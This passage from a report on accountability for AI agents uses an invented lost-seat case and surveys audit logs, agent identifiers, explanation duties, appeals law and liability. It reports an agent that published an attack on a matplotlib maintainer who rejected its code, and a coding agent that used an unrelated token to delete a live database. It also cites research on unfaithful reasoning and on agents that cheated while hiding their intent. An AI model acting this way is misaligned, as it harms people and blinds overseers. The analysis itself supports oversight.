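| Recovery | How can anyone repair the effect? | The fare rules prevent a refund, but somebody could still compensate him. |
| Contestation | How can the affected person get a review? | He can write to the airline, but has no channel to the agent's provider. |

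Karl lost his seat at the checkpoint, because nobody could get it back afterwards. He could still claim the price of his ticket on the ground that nobody with authority over his seat had agreed to give it up. His best evidence is Ruth's instruction and a log showing what the agent did with it. He can see neither, so he loses that claim at the trace. The airline will reply that the person who made the booking sent a valid instruction, and he has no evidence to rebut that.

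Shi and DiFranzo discuss a similar booking and conclude that another traveller may need the same access to a review as the customer who used the agent. Karl can ring Ruth and ask to see her agent's log, but a patient who loses an appointment to a stranger's agent can't do that.

### What outsiders can see

Shi and DiFranzo also examined how much of this path is visible to the public. They read 63 documents from 2020 onwards, of which 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They counted a function as clearly visible only if a document gave explicit evidence of it and enough detail to recognise its role.

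| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Placement of checkpoints | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(In three rows, the function did not apply to one document.)

The standards were fairly strict. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, and asking the same model to check its own work did not automatically count as independent validation. Many documents fell into the middle columns because they mentioned human review or rollback without specifying when the review took place or which effects were reversible. The only clear case of contestability was a general framework for designing AI that people can challenge, not an account of a working agent. Thirty documents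 clearly recognised effects on third parties, but few described a procedure for them.

These counts don't measure how common such controls are in products. Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose the documents, favouring those with plenty of technical detail. One person did the main coding, and Shi and DiFranzo report no check by a second coder. They also looked only at public material, so they may have missed controls such as an airline's complaints team that no research paper mentions. A paper on how agents use web browsers has little reason to discuss refunds. But the 17 documents that were not research papers showed a similar pattern, with tools clearly visible in 11, traces in 9 and contestability in 1.

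So part of the gap probably comes from what engineers like to write about. But a complaints procedure is of little use to Karl if he can't find it.

### One record, three views

Many products already keep logs, though mainly for users and engineers. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents they studied provided detailed traces of their actions and another 6 showed summaries of their reasoning. *Auditable Agents* (2026) instead sets out what an auditor needs to know to reach a verdict: what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether this broke a stated rule, which person or component was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration. If required evidence is missing, the auditor can't decide whether the agent complied.

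Shi and DiFranzo want each record to connect the user's request, the permission, the relevant policy, the agent's action, the data it touched, the time, any checks and any handover to a person. One action identifier would hold all this together, and different people would see different parts. For Karl's seat, the views might look like this:

| Field | Ruth | Auditor | Karl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action identifier, action and time | Yes | Yes | Yes, for his own seat |
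| Ruth's instruction and the agent's limits | Yes | Yes | Only the part the agent relied on |
| Fare rules and other material the agent read | Summary | Yes, with versions | The rule for his ticket |
| Checks and approvals | Yes | Yes, with any overrides | Whether anyone approved the cancellation |
| Versions of the model and surrounding software | No | Yes | No |
| Other travellers' details and payments | Yes | Where relevant | No |
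| Who reviews complaints, and possible remedies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent would send the identifier with its request, and the airline would store it and include it in its email to Karl. He could then quote it to the airline or the provider, and either would find the same event. Without the identifier, someone would have to match a booking reference in one company's files with one step among hundreds in the other's.

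The record should also preserve what the agent read, because web pages change. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system that logs the address, version and author of each document an agent consults, and when the agent opened it. If the airline later rewrote its fare rules, an auditor could still find out which version the agent had used.

Somebody might also alter the record itself. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a log that links each record to the one before by a hash, so any later change breaks the chain. The log includes refused requests as well as accepted ones, and a separate program can check the decisions without relying on the software that made them. But a company that controls the whole chain could change an entry and rebuild the chain, so an outside party should hold a copy of the latest hash.

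If several agents shared the work, the record would have to show how it passed between them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging every handover and deciding in advance which person or organisation will be accountable for each part. That would make it harder for Ruth, the provider and the airline to blame each other.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A complete log of Ruth's agent might contain her emails, her movements and her friends' messages. If she used the agent at work, her employer could use the log to monitor her. Shreya Chappidi and colleagues (2025) found that keeping records for accountability can increase surveillance and change how people work. Shi and DiFranzo cite this research and propose limiting records by purpose, who may see them and how long they are kept. They reject the idea that more logging is always better.

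Time limits are hard to set because an affected person may be slow to notice what an agent did. Karl might not open the airline's email until the week of the flight. A provider could keep the short record of each consequential action until well after the trip and delete the rest of the log sooner, unless a dispute begins.

The extract of the record that Karl sees also has to protect Ruth's privacy. If her instruction included a remark about his finances, he doesn't need to read that remark to contest the cancellation. But if Ruth or the provider prepares the extract, they might leave out an embarrassing line that is relevant to his challenge. An auditor should be able to compare the extract with the full record.

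Trade secrecy is a weak reason for refusing Karl his view, because that view contains nothing about how the model works. The auditor may need the provider's hidden instructions and software versions, but can examine them in confidence.

### Agent identifiers

An action identifier helps Karl find the event, but he may also need to find out whose agent it was. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would link an action to a particular agent and to its user, developer and deployer. The model's name isn't enough, because millions of people may use the same model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) therefore proposed an identifier for each running copy, or "instance", much as a number plate identifies a particular car and not just its make. The identifier could also carry certificates about the instance.

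*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes a hypothetical shopping agent that malfunctions and floods forums and shops with bad requests while its user isn't paying attention. One shop can block the agent, but it can move on to the next. If the agent carried a common identifier, the shops could warn each other about it.

Number plates also show how to limit the loss of privacy. A website could see only a code, while a registry kept the owner's name and released it for a good reason. Attackers could still steal identifiers or use them to target particular people's agents. *AI Identity* adds that anyone with a copy of a model can run it many times at once, so nobody can guarantee that an identifier belongs to only one copy unless it is tied to hardware.

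Few agents had anything of this kind by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that, of the 30 agents they studied, 7 published stable details that websites could use to recognise them, while 6 used browser details that made them look like people using Chrome. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests so that websites could verify their origin. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it was too early to know whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale.

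### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent without an accountable owner harmed Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts that an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a minor code improvement that looked AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, responded with a link to a blog post attacking him. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post, which accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and complained that he had rejected the code because an AI wrote it.

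Shambaugh described the affair in a series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He had almost everything that Karl lacked, including the text of the 1,100-word attack and the public log of the account's activity. From the log he worked out that the agent had been active for 59 hours straight and had published the attack eight hours in, which he considers good evidence that it was acting autonomously. But unlike Karl, who at least has Ruth, he had nobody to hold responsible.

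Someone then anonymously claimed to run the agent. In their account, which Shambaugh published, they called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They ran it with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and switched between several companies' models so that no company could see everything it did. When the agent reported a comment from another programmer, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and The Decoder reports that they apologised.

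Very little of this is verified. The statement's writer apparently had access to the agent's blog, where it appeared, but nobody has publicly confirmed who they are. Outsiders have no log of the writer's instructions to the agent. Taken literally, one line of the statement is an admission that the writer told the agent what to say, though they probably left out a "not". They did not explain why they kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

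Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. 404 Media was also cautious, calling it an "alleged" agent and pointing out that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents.

If the code-hosting site, GitHub, had required a verified owner for each agent's account, Shambaugh could have demanded that this person take the post down, or perhaps sued them. But anyone who assembles an agent on their own computer can register it as a human. Shambaugh wants rules for identifying agents and tracing their owners, which platforms would have to enforce. To catch people who don't cooperate, a platform might have to check every user, including the many who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

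The agent's statements did not establish who was in charge. In one comment it reported that its operator had told it to stop wasting time on arguments, but it also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that advice.

### The duty to explain

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) argues that people who exercise power through algorithms owe the public an explanation of how they use it. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes when they can't do the same in return. Even well-used power exposes people to wrongful interference, makes them less than equals and takes decisions out of their shared control. Those who hold power must therefore follow proper rules and have a right to it, as well as achieve good results. Under what Lazar calls the publicity requirement, the public must be able to find out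 how they make decisions and who authorised them, because otherwise it can't judge whether they follow proper rules and have a right to their power.

In one of Lazar's examples, a town uses a secret computer system to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. The system may have chosen this person, but Lazar argues that because nobody can show that it did, the town has failed to give its constables any authority over you. An agent that can't show Karl its mandate is in a similar position.

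However, Lazar's strict duty applies to high-stakes power that governs people, so it fits the provider's general rule about cancelling other people's seats better than Ruth's single request. Each cancellation matters little to the public, but Lazar thinks such small stakes can add up to a great deal of power. The duty is also owed mainly to the political community, and a general explanation of how a system works may satisfy it. The provider could meet it by publicly justifying its rule, but Karl might still not know what happened to his own seat.

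Karl's need for an individual explanation is more practical, since he can't pursue his claim without one. Some philosophers, including Kate Vredenburgh, argue that people have a moral right to an explanation of decisions that affect them. Lazar considers this right compatible with a duty to the public. Whether Karl has a legal right to an explanation depends on where he lives and what kind of decision it was.

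Lazar argues that an explanation should identify the rules and evidence behind a decision, show whether similar cases get similar treatment, identify the people who contributed to the outcome, and trace authority back to its source. He does not ask for a technical account of the model. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent people thousands of notices for welfare debts. The crucial discovery was that the system averaged their incomes, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied.

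Patients might reasonably prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that trials can measure how well a treatment works, and that doctors usually want what their patients want. Neither reassurance applies to Karl, because no trial shows that travel agents treat companions fairly, and this one was working to save Ruth money. Where people might exploit a system if they knew its rules, Lazar says companies can explain it in confidence to the public's representatives. Users can't settle the matter for others by accepting a provider's terms, because they have no authority to accept burdens on others' behalf.

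*Beyond transparency* is more critical of the usual ways of explaining algorithms. It argues that publishing information about a system, or telling people what would have changed its decision, can leave them dependent on experts and officials. For example, the provider might tell Karl that he would have kept his seat if he had bought a changeable ticket. This could be true and useful for his next trip, but it makes the loss look like the result of his own choice and leaves out the people who allowed an agent to give up his seat.

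### Asking the agent for its reasons

The easiest explanation to get would come from the agent. It might write that Karl's fare couldn't be changed and that moving the others kept the cost down. Researchers call such an account "faithful" if it reflects what produced the decision. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what developers call a chain of thought, but this may not be faithful either.

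In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. They added hints to exam questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

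Newer models may do better or worse. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review of this research, reports that written reasoning influences the answer more when the problem needs a lot of computation and when developers have trained the model specifically to reason. Large models without that training often reach their answers without relying on the reasoning they write. The review calls faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer, "a highly unstable transparency signal", and warns that training can reward models for giving reasons that sound acceptable. In one experiment it describes, agents under too much training pressure learned to cheat while hiding their intent in their written reasoning.

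*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) finds a different weakness in agents, which carried out the decisions they stated but failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. If Ruth's agent had written "cancel Karl's seat", that line would have been good evidence of what it was about to do, but the reasoning before it might not have supported the decision. Such measurements are also sensitive to method, since the rate of mismatch between stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold depending on how the researchers extracted the decision from the text.

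An agent's explanation is still useful as a hypothesis that someone can test. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes changing the factor given as decisive in a model's explanation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. An auditor could rerun the booking with a changeable ticket for Karl. If the agent still dropped him, the fare was probably not the reason. The auditor would need many runs, because the same model can respond differently to the same input, and would also need the original software version and everything the agent had read. That is too much work for one £180 ticket, but a regulator with a thousand similar complaints might do it.

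Lazar argues that officials can explain a decision by its procedure, evidence and authority, without anyone having to know what they were thinking. He is answering some critics who say it is unfair to expect more of machines than of people, who also invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. Karl needs to show that nobody with authority over his seat agreed to give it up and that the agent never asked, and neither point depends on what happened inside the model. The provider's staff can tell him more than the agent can about why it was able to do that, because they chose when it has to stop and ask.

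## Appeals, reversal and compensation

Even if the provider's staff tell Karl everything, and he can prove that nobody asked him about his seat, he still has no seat and is still £180 out of pocket. To get either back, he needs an appeal, in which someone with the power to change the decision reviews it.

### The parts of an appeal

An appeal procedure must specify who may appeal and by when, who must prove what, who reviews the decision and by what standard, and what the reviewer can order. A poor rule on any of these points can cause a well-founded appeal to fail.

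The right rules depend on who is complaining. If Ruth objects that her agent booked a £450 hotel to earn its provider a commission, her dispute is with a company she chose and has a contract with. Karl is complaining about an agent he neither chose nor instructed. A fair procedure might treat the two complaints like this:

| Part | Ruth, about the hotel | Karl, about his seat |
|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal | Any user of the agent | Anyone who lost something through the agent's action |
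| Deadline | Runs from when she could have learned of the commission | Runs from when he learned that an agent had acted |
| Burden of proof | The provider shows that the choice served her | The provider or airline shows that someone with authority over the seat agreed |
| Reviewer | The provider's staff, then an outside body | Someone who works for neither Ruth nor the provider |
| Standard | Did the agent read her instructions reasonably and put her interests first? | Did anyone have the right to give up his seat? |
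| Remedy | The £250 difference | The seat if it is still free, otherwise money |

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, is a precedent for opening appeals to outsiders. It requires platforms to hear complaints from users whose posts they removed and from people who reported someone else's post that the platform left up.

Payment law offers a model for the burden of proof. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must show that it authenticated the payment properly. A record that somebody used the card is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. A similar rule for AI agents would put the burden of proof on the companies that hold the logs and give them a reason to keep good records.

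Deadlines for appeals, like those for deleting records, should allow for harm that people discover late. According to the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a guide to AI agents from the UK's data protection regulator, harm may go unnoticed for longer when people oversee their agents less.

Reviewers often ask only whether a decision was reasonable. That test suits many of Ruth's complaints, because she gave her agent discretion and a reasonable choice can turn out badly. It would be unfair to Karl, because even if the agent read "keep the extra cost down" reasonably, Ruth may have had no authority to give away his seat. His reviewer should decide afresh whether she had that authority.

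### What the law offers today

The best-known right to challenge a machine's decision is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits them or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

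The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would remove the principle that automated decisions are prohibited except in limited cases. The original article still applies because the proposal is not yet law. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that national governments agreed their position in October 2026, but final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own.

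The EU's Court of Justice has strengthened the right in two rulings. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score led a lender to turn down a loan applicant. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the court agreed with SCHUFA, the applicant could have demanded answers only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

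In February 2025 the court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit check had led to someone being refused a phone contract worth €10 a month. The court held that people can demand a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. If the company claims the material is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

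Karl will struggle to use any of this against Ruth, because the GDPR exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes. Moving a group of friends to another flight probably qualifies, although the court reads the exemption narrowly. In 2014 it refused to exempt a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), leaves out agents in domestic use but notes that they may also raise compliance questions.

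The exemption doesn't protect the companies that supply the tools, so Karl could turn to the provider or the airline. He would have to show that a machine alone made the decision, and the airline would answer that its customer made it. Karl could reply, by analogy with the SCHUFA case, that the airline relied entirely on the agent's choice, which was therefore the real decision. The analogy is clever but strained, because SCHUFA was predicting how a person would behave, while Ruth's agent was only rearranging a booking.

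He would also have to show that the effect was significant. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains that the AEPD considers a decision's effects and how meaningfully people were involved, and that using an autonomous system doesn't by itself trigger Article 22. According to PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI*, the AEPD also recognises that some actions, such as entering contracts and deleting data, may fall below the threshold but still carry risks. A £180 seat on a holiday flight probably falls below it too, although the €10 phone contract shows that the sum alone doesn't decide this.

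The UK has loosened its rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a general ban with a more permissive system built on safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new system applies only to decisions made from 5 February 2026. People can still contest significant automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene. Organisations must also have a procedure for data protection complaints from 19 June, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). Karl could use this procedure to ask the airline about his data, but his real complaint is about a seat. UK law also keeps the household exemption, so its data protection rules still do not bind Ruth.

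Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system has the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list of high-risk uses, in the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), includes hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits and healthcare. It doesn't include travel, or an agent that books the last hospital appointment for a private person. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal purposes.

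Even people affected by a decision on the list may have to wait. The right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify these systems as high-risk take effect only on 2 December 2027, and companies will probably argue that nobody can use the right until then. Article 86 also doesn't entitle anyone to have a decision reversed. Under Article 85, Karl could complain to the authority that supervises AI products if he suspected a breach of the Act. The authority must take his complaint into account in its monitoring, but the article doesn't require it to get his money back.

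Chargebacks are more practical. A cardholder asks the card's issuer to reverse a payment, usually within 120 days, and the seller must justify the charge or lose the money. This would help Ruth if the hotel did not exist. It would help much less if her agent booked a real hotel that she didn't need, because the hotel supplied what the agent ordered. If the agent spent more than her £750 limit, she could argue that she never authorised the payment. Her bank might reply that she gave the agent her card, and a signed record of the limit would then be her best evidence.

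Only the cardholder can ask for a chargeback. If Ruth paid for all six tickets and Karl repaid her by bank transfer, he has no card payment to dispute. He could bring a small claim in court, which costs about £35 to start for a claim of £180. But he would need to work out whom to sue and on what ground, and most people would not sue a friend over that amount.

### How many errors do appeals correct?

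Even a perfect reviewer can't correct an error that nobody brings forward. A simple measure takes this into account. Let n be the chance that the affected person notices an error, c the chance that someone who notices it challenges it, and r the chance that the review correctly reverses it. Then:

share of errors corrected = n × c × r

As an invented example, suppose AI agents make 10,000 harmful errors, and n is 40%, c is 5% and r is 80%. Of the 10,000 people affected, 4,000 notice, 200 of those complain, and 160 get the error corrected, which is 1.6% of everyone affected.

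| Change | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 160 |
| Every review reaches the right result | 200 |
| Everyone notices | 400 |
| Half of those who notice complain | 1,600 |
| Everyone who notices complains | 3,200 |

Doubling any factor would double the result, but some can increase more than others. The accuracy of review can rise by only a quarter, while notice can rise by a factor of two and a half and the rate of challenge by a factor of twenty. A company that spent its whole budget on better reviewers would gain at most 40 more corrections.

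Complaints procedures do little for losses that users rarely notice. If only 1% of users ever discover that a commission influenced their hotel booking, no complaints procedure can correct more than 1% of those errors. Disclosure and routine inspection would then do far more good than an easier complaint form.

When a loss is visible, as Karl's is, the effort of complaining strongly affects whether people appeal. If Karl thinks he has an even chance of recovering £180, an appeal is worth £90 to him, which may justify an evening's work. For a £10 loss it would be worth £5, and he would let it go. To reduce that effort, the airline's email could link to an appeal form with the booking and the agent's action already filled in, or Karl could have his own AI agent write the appeal.

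Making it easier to appeal also brings in more weak appeals. Suppose the 10,000 errors occurred among a million actions, and one in a thousand people with a correct result appeals anyway. That adds 990 appeals to the 200 justified ones. If reviewers wrongly grant a tenth of the 990, they create 99 new errors while correcting 160. Someone has to pay for the new errors too, perhaps a hotel that must refund a valid booking.

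In this example, reviewers grant 259 of 1,190 appeals (22%), even though they catch 80% of the real errors that reach them. The published share of successful appeals is therefore a poor measure of the reviewers' accuracy.

Actual appeal rates vary widely. The health research organisation KFF found that Medicare Advantage insurers in the United States refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of those, so appeals changed about one refusal in ten. In the plans sold through the federal HealthCare.gov marketplace, patients appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims that year, and insurers upheld 56% of the refusals they reconsidered. Patients in both groups could have had thousands of dollars at stake, so an appeal rate of 5% seems high for a holiday booking.

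The DSA gives users of online platforms two ways to challenge a platform's decision. They can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. They can then go to an independent dispute body, although its ruling doesn't bind the platform. The European Commission's figures suggest that platforms reverse roughly a third of the decisions that users challenge through internal complaints. In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies reviewed about 1,800 cases from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

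Very few of the millions of internal complaints that platforms receive go on to the independent bodies, and those that do may be unusually strong cases. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, reported in September 2025 that it had found against the platform in more than three-quarters of some 1,500 decisions. Many of these were default rulings, made because the platform had not handed over the disputed content. A similar default ruling would help Karl if the provider refused to produce its log.

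None of these figures shows what share of errors was corrected, because nobody knows how many unchallenged decisions were wrong. Estimating that number would require reviewing a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

One successful appeal can also lead to many corrections if the provider looks for similar errors. Abiri wants remedies that fix the rule as well as the outcome. If Karl won, the provider could stop its agents from removing other passengers and search its records for people who had lost seats in the same way. If a search found half of the 9,840 uncorrected errors in the invented example, the provider could correct 4,920, about thirty times as many as the appeals did.

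### MiDAS and Robodebt

Michigan's unemployment agency shows how a formal right of appeal can be almost useless. From October 2013 until August 2015, the agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to accuse people of benefit fraud, in many cases without any human review. The agency sent its questions to online accounts that many people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud. They then had 30 days to appeal a decision they might never have seen.

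The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong.

Some of the victims sued, and the state argued that they had missed a six-month deadline that began with the agency's notices. In 2019 Michigan's Supreme Court held that the six months began when the state took their money. In 2022 it ruled that they could seek damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year, by which time the earliest victims had waited almost nine years.

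People won appeals against debts raised by Australia's Robodebt scheme, but the government kept running it. The system averaged people's annual income, which produced debts they didn't owe. Officials expected them to disprove these debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt.

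The government did not challenge Carney's rulings at a higher level, where a decision would have been public, and it kept using the method on everyone else. Decisions at Carney's level did not bind officials in other cases, and the tribunal did not publish them, so the next person to receive a notice had no way of knowing about them. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It later refunded about A$750 million, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

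Carney's review was accurate, and the appeal worked for the people who reached him. A company could repeat the government's conduct at little expense by refunding each passenger who complained about a lost seat, asking for confidentiality, and leaving its agents' instructions unchanged. Publishing anonymized appeal outcomes would make this harder.

### Does an appeal make a decision seem fairer?

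Tyler's research on courts suggests that people accept a loss more readily if someone has heard them out. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) tested whether something similar holds for automated decisions. They gave 267 people a scenario about a loan application and varied whether the process included an explanation, a human overseer and a way to contest the result. Explanations improved people's ratings of how fairly the process informed them, and the chance to contest improved their ratings of the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect.

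In a study by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues (2022), participants choosing between review procedures preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. They also judged a review fairer if they thought it gave them a better chance of winning. The preference for a human reviewer is compatible with Yurrita and colleagues' finding about oversight, because people could easily care little about whether someone supervises a system in general but a lot about who hears their own case.

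In 2020 Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several ways of appealing against automated moderation on social media. None made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, and none gave people a greater sense of control. Some participants used their appeals to object to automated moderation itself, which someone reviewing a single case could do little about.

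The people in these experiments had no loan or flight of their own to lose, and someone who has lost £180 may be harder to satisfy. People can also feel fairly treated when they haven't been. In a small study by Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019), people trusted a system about as much when its explanations contained no real information as when they were genuine. In Anthropic's market experiment, people whose agents got them worse prices rated their deals just as fair as everyone else did.

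A provider could improve its satisfaction scores with a courteous form and an empty explanation, without reversing any decisions. A fair appeals process can also score badly, because people who lose may be angry. Surveys are a good way to find out whether people understand a procedure and feel able to use it, but someone has to check the decisions to find out whether it works.

### Undoing an action and paying for it

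The best remedy for a wrong cancellation is usually to undo it. Engineers call this rollback, and it works only while the system still controls everything that changed. The airline could have put Karl's name back a minute after removing it, but not after selling the seat to somebody else.

Longer tasks need a different method because they change several systems in turn. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed pairing each step of such a task with a compensating step. If the task fails partway through, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. To abandon Ruth's new plans, her agent would cancel the hotel and then move the flights back. Garcia-Molina and Salem noted that this may not restore the exact original state. The hotel may keep a fee, and the old flight may now cost more.

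An agent could look for these compensating steps before it starts. An action that has none is a good place for a checkpoint. The AEPD lists the reversibility of agents' actions among the measures organisations can adopt.

A delay can also make an action reversible. In the United States, airlines must either hold a fare for 24 hours or let customers cancel without charge within 24 hours of booking, provided the flight is at least a week away. The 14-day right to cancel many online purchases in the EU and the UK doesn't cover plane tickets. Neither rule was written for passengers like Karl. An airline could protect them by holding a removed passenger's seat for a day and explaining how to reclaim it. It might occasionally lose a sale, but the losses would be modest if it did this only for group bookings.

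If nobody can undo the action, the remedy has to be money, and the right amount is often more than a refund. Suppose a new ticket on Karl's original flight costs £260. A £180 refund would leave him £80 short. Courts generally try to put people in the position they would have been in without the wrong, so £260 is the better starting point if he still wants to travel that weekend. If he had the flu and would have missed the flight anyway, an apology and a change to the agent's rules would be more useful than arguing about damages.

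Working out each person's loss takes time and discourages small claims. European air passenger rules avoid this by setting fixed payments for some cancellations and overbooked flights. A fixed sum for losing a seat to somebody else's AI agent would overpay some passengers and underpay others, but many more would claim it.

Other losses are harder to price. If an agent sends Ruth's medical records to a stranger, paying her would acknowledge the harm but not repair it. Even appeals that work well are a poor safeguard against actions like that.

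### Automated and decentralised judges

A human reviewer can cost several hundred pounds, which is too much for a £180 dispute. Software already settles many simple cases. eBay has reported handling around 60 million disputes a year, about 90% of them without its staff, largely by guiding buyers and sellers towards a settlement. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews its decisions before they become final.

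*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling disputes between AI agents at "machine speed", partly through decentralised courts modelled on Kleros. Kleros runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. People deposit tokens for a chance to serve as jurors, and software picks a few at random to read the evidence and vote. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a reward, while those in the minority lose part of their deposit. The losing party can pay to appeal to a larger jury.

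Such a jury is reliable only if its members tend to be right individually. Suppose each juror votes independently and has a 70% chance of being right. A majority of three jurors will be right 78% of the time, and a majority of seven 87%. But in a misleading case, where each juror has only a 40% chance, three jurors will be right 35% of the time and seven only 29%, so an appeal from three jurors to seven makes a wrong result more likely.

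Karl's case could easily mislead a juror who spends five minutes on it, because the file contains a valid instruction and a non-refundable ticket. The rewards make this worse because a juror who spots the real issue will lose money by voting for Karl if the other jurors miss it. AI jurors would be cheaper, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so enlarging the jury would improve its decisions very little.

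Chaffer and colleagues also propose checking agents' actions against formal rules. When an agent breaks a rule, the software would identify the rule and the facts that triggered it, and work out the smallest change that would have made the action comply. For Karl, it might report that the agent removed a passenger without that passenger's consent, and that asking him first would have been enough. That explanation would be clearer than any he has received so far. But somebody has to write the rule beforehand, and the booking record can't show whether the six friends had agreed over dinner that Ruth could do as she liked with the tickets.

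The scheme builds on earlier work in which an agent that breaks the rules moves from "active" to "warned" and then faces sanctions. Warnings and sanctions might protect the next passenger, but they don't compensate Karl. To pay compensation, an automated court needs access to money, such as a deposit from the provider.

The EU AI Act classifies some uses of AI in alternative dispute resolution as high-risk, where the system interprets facts and law and applies the law to the facts much as it might for a judge. From December 2027, these systems will have to meet the Act's stricter requirements for high-risk AI, and people who lose may be able to demand an explanation under Article 86.

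Private courts also depend on the parties' consent. Ruth may have agreed to one in her provider's terms, but Karl has not agreed to any terms. A provider could let people like him bring claims there and promise to honour the result, while leaving them free to go to an ordinary court if they lose.

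## Liability and regulatory supervision

Karl can sue only a person or a company for his £180. He can't sue the AI agent because, as the law firm Bristows notes in *Spotlight on agentic AI*, AI agents have no legal personality. If the law makes nobody else pay, Karl bears the loss, even though he had less control over the agent than anyone else involved.

### The possible defendants

An accident at a small software company shows how many parties can be involved in a single action by an AI agent. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a problem with its login details in late April. The agent found an access token for the company's cloud service in an unrelated file and, without being told to, used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database.

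PocketOS was the agent's principal and the company that the car rental businesses relied on. Cursor was the provider. Anthropic developed the model, so the model developer is a fourth candidate for liability, alongside the principal, the deployer and the provider. One company may fill two of these roles, as Meta does if it trains the model behind its own agent.

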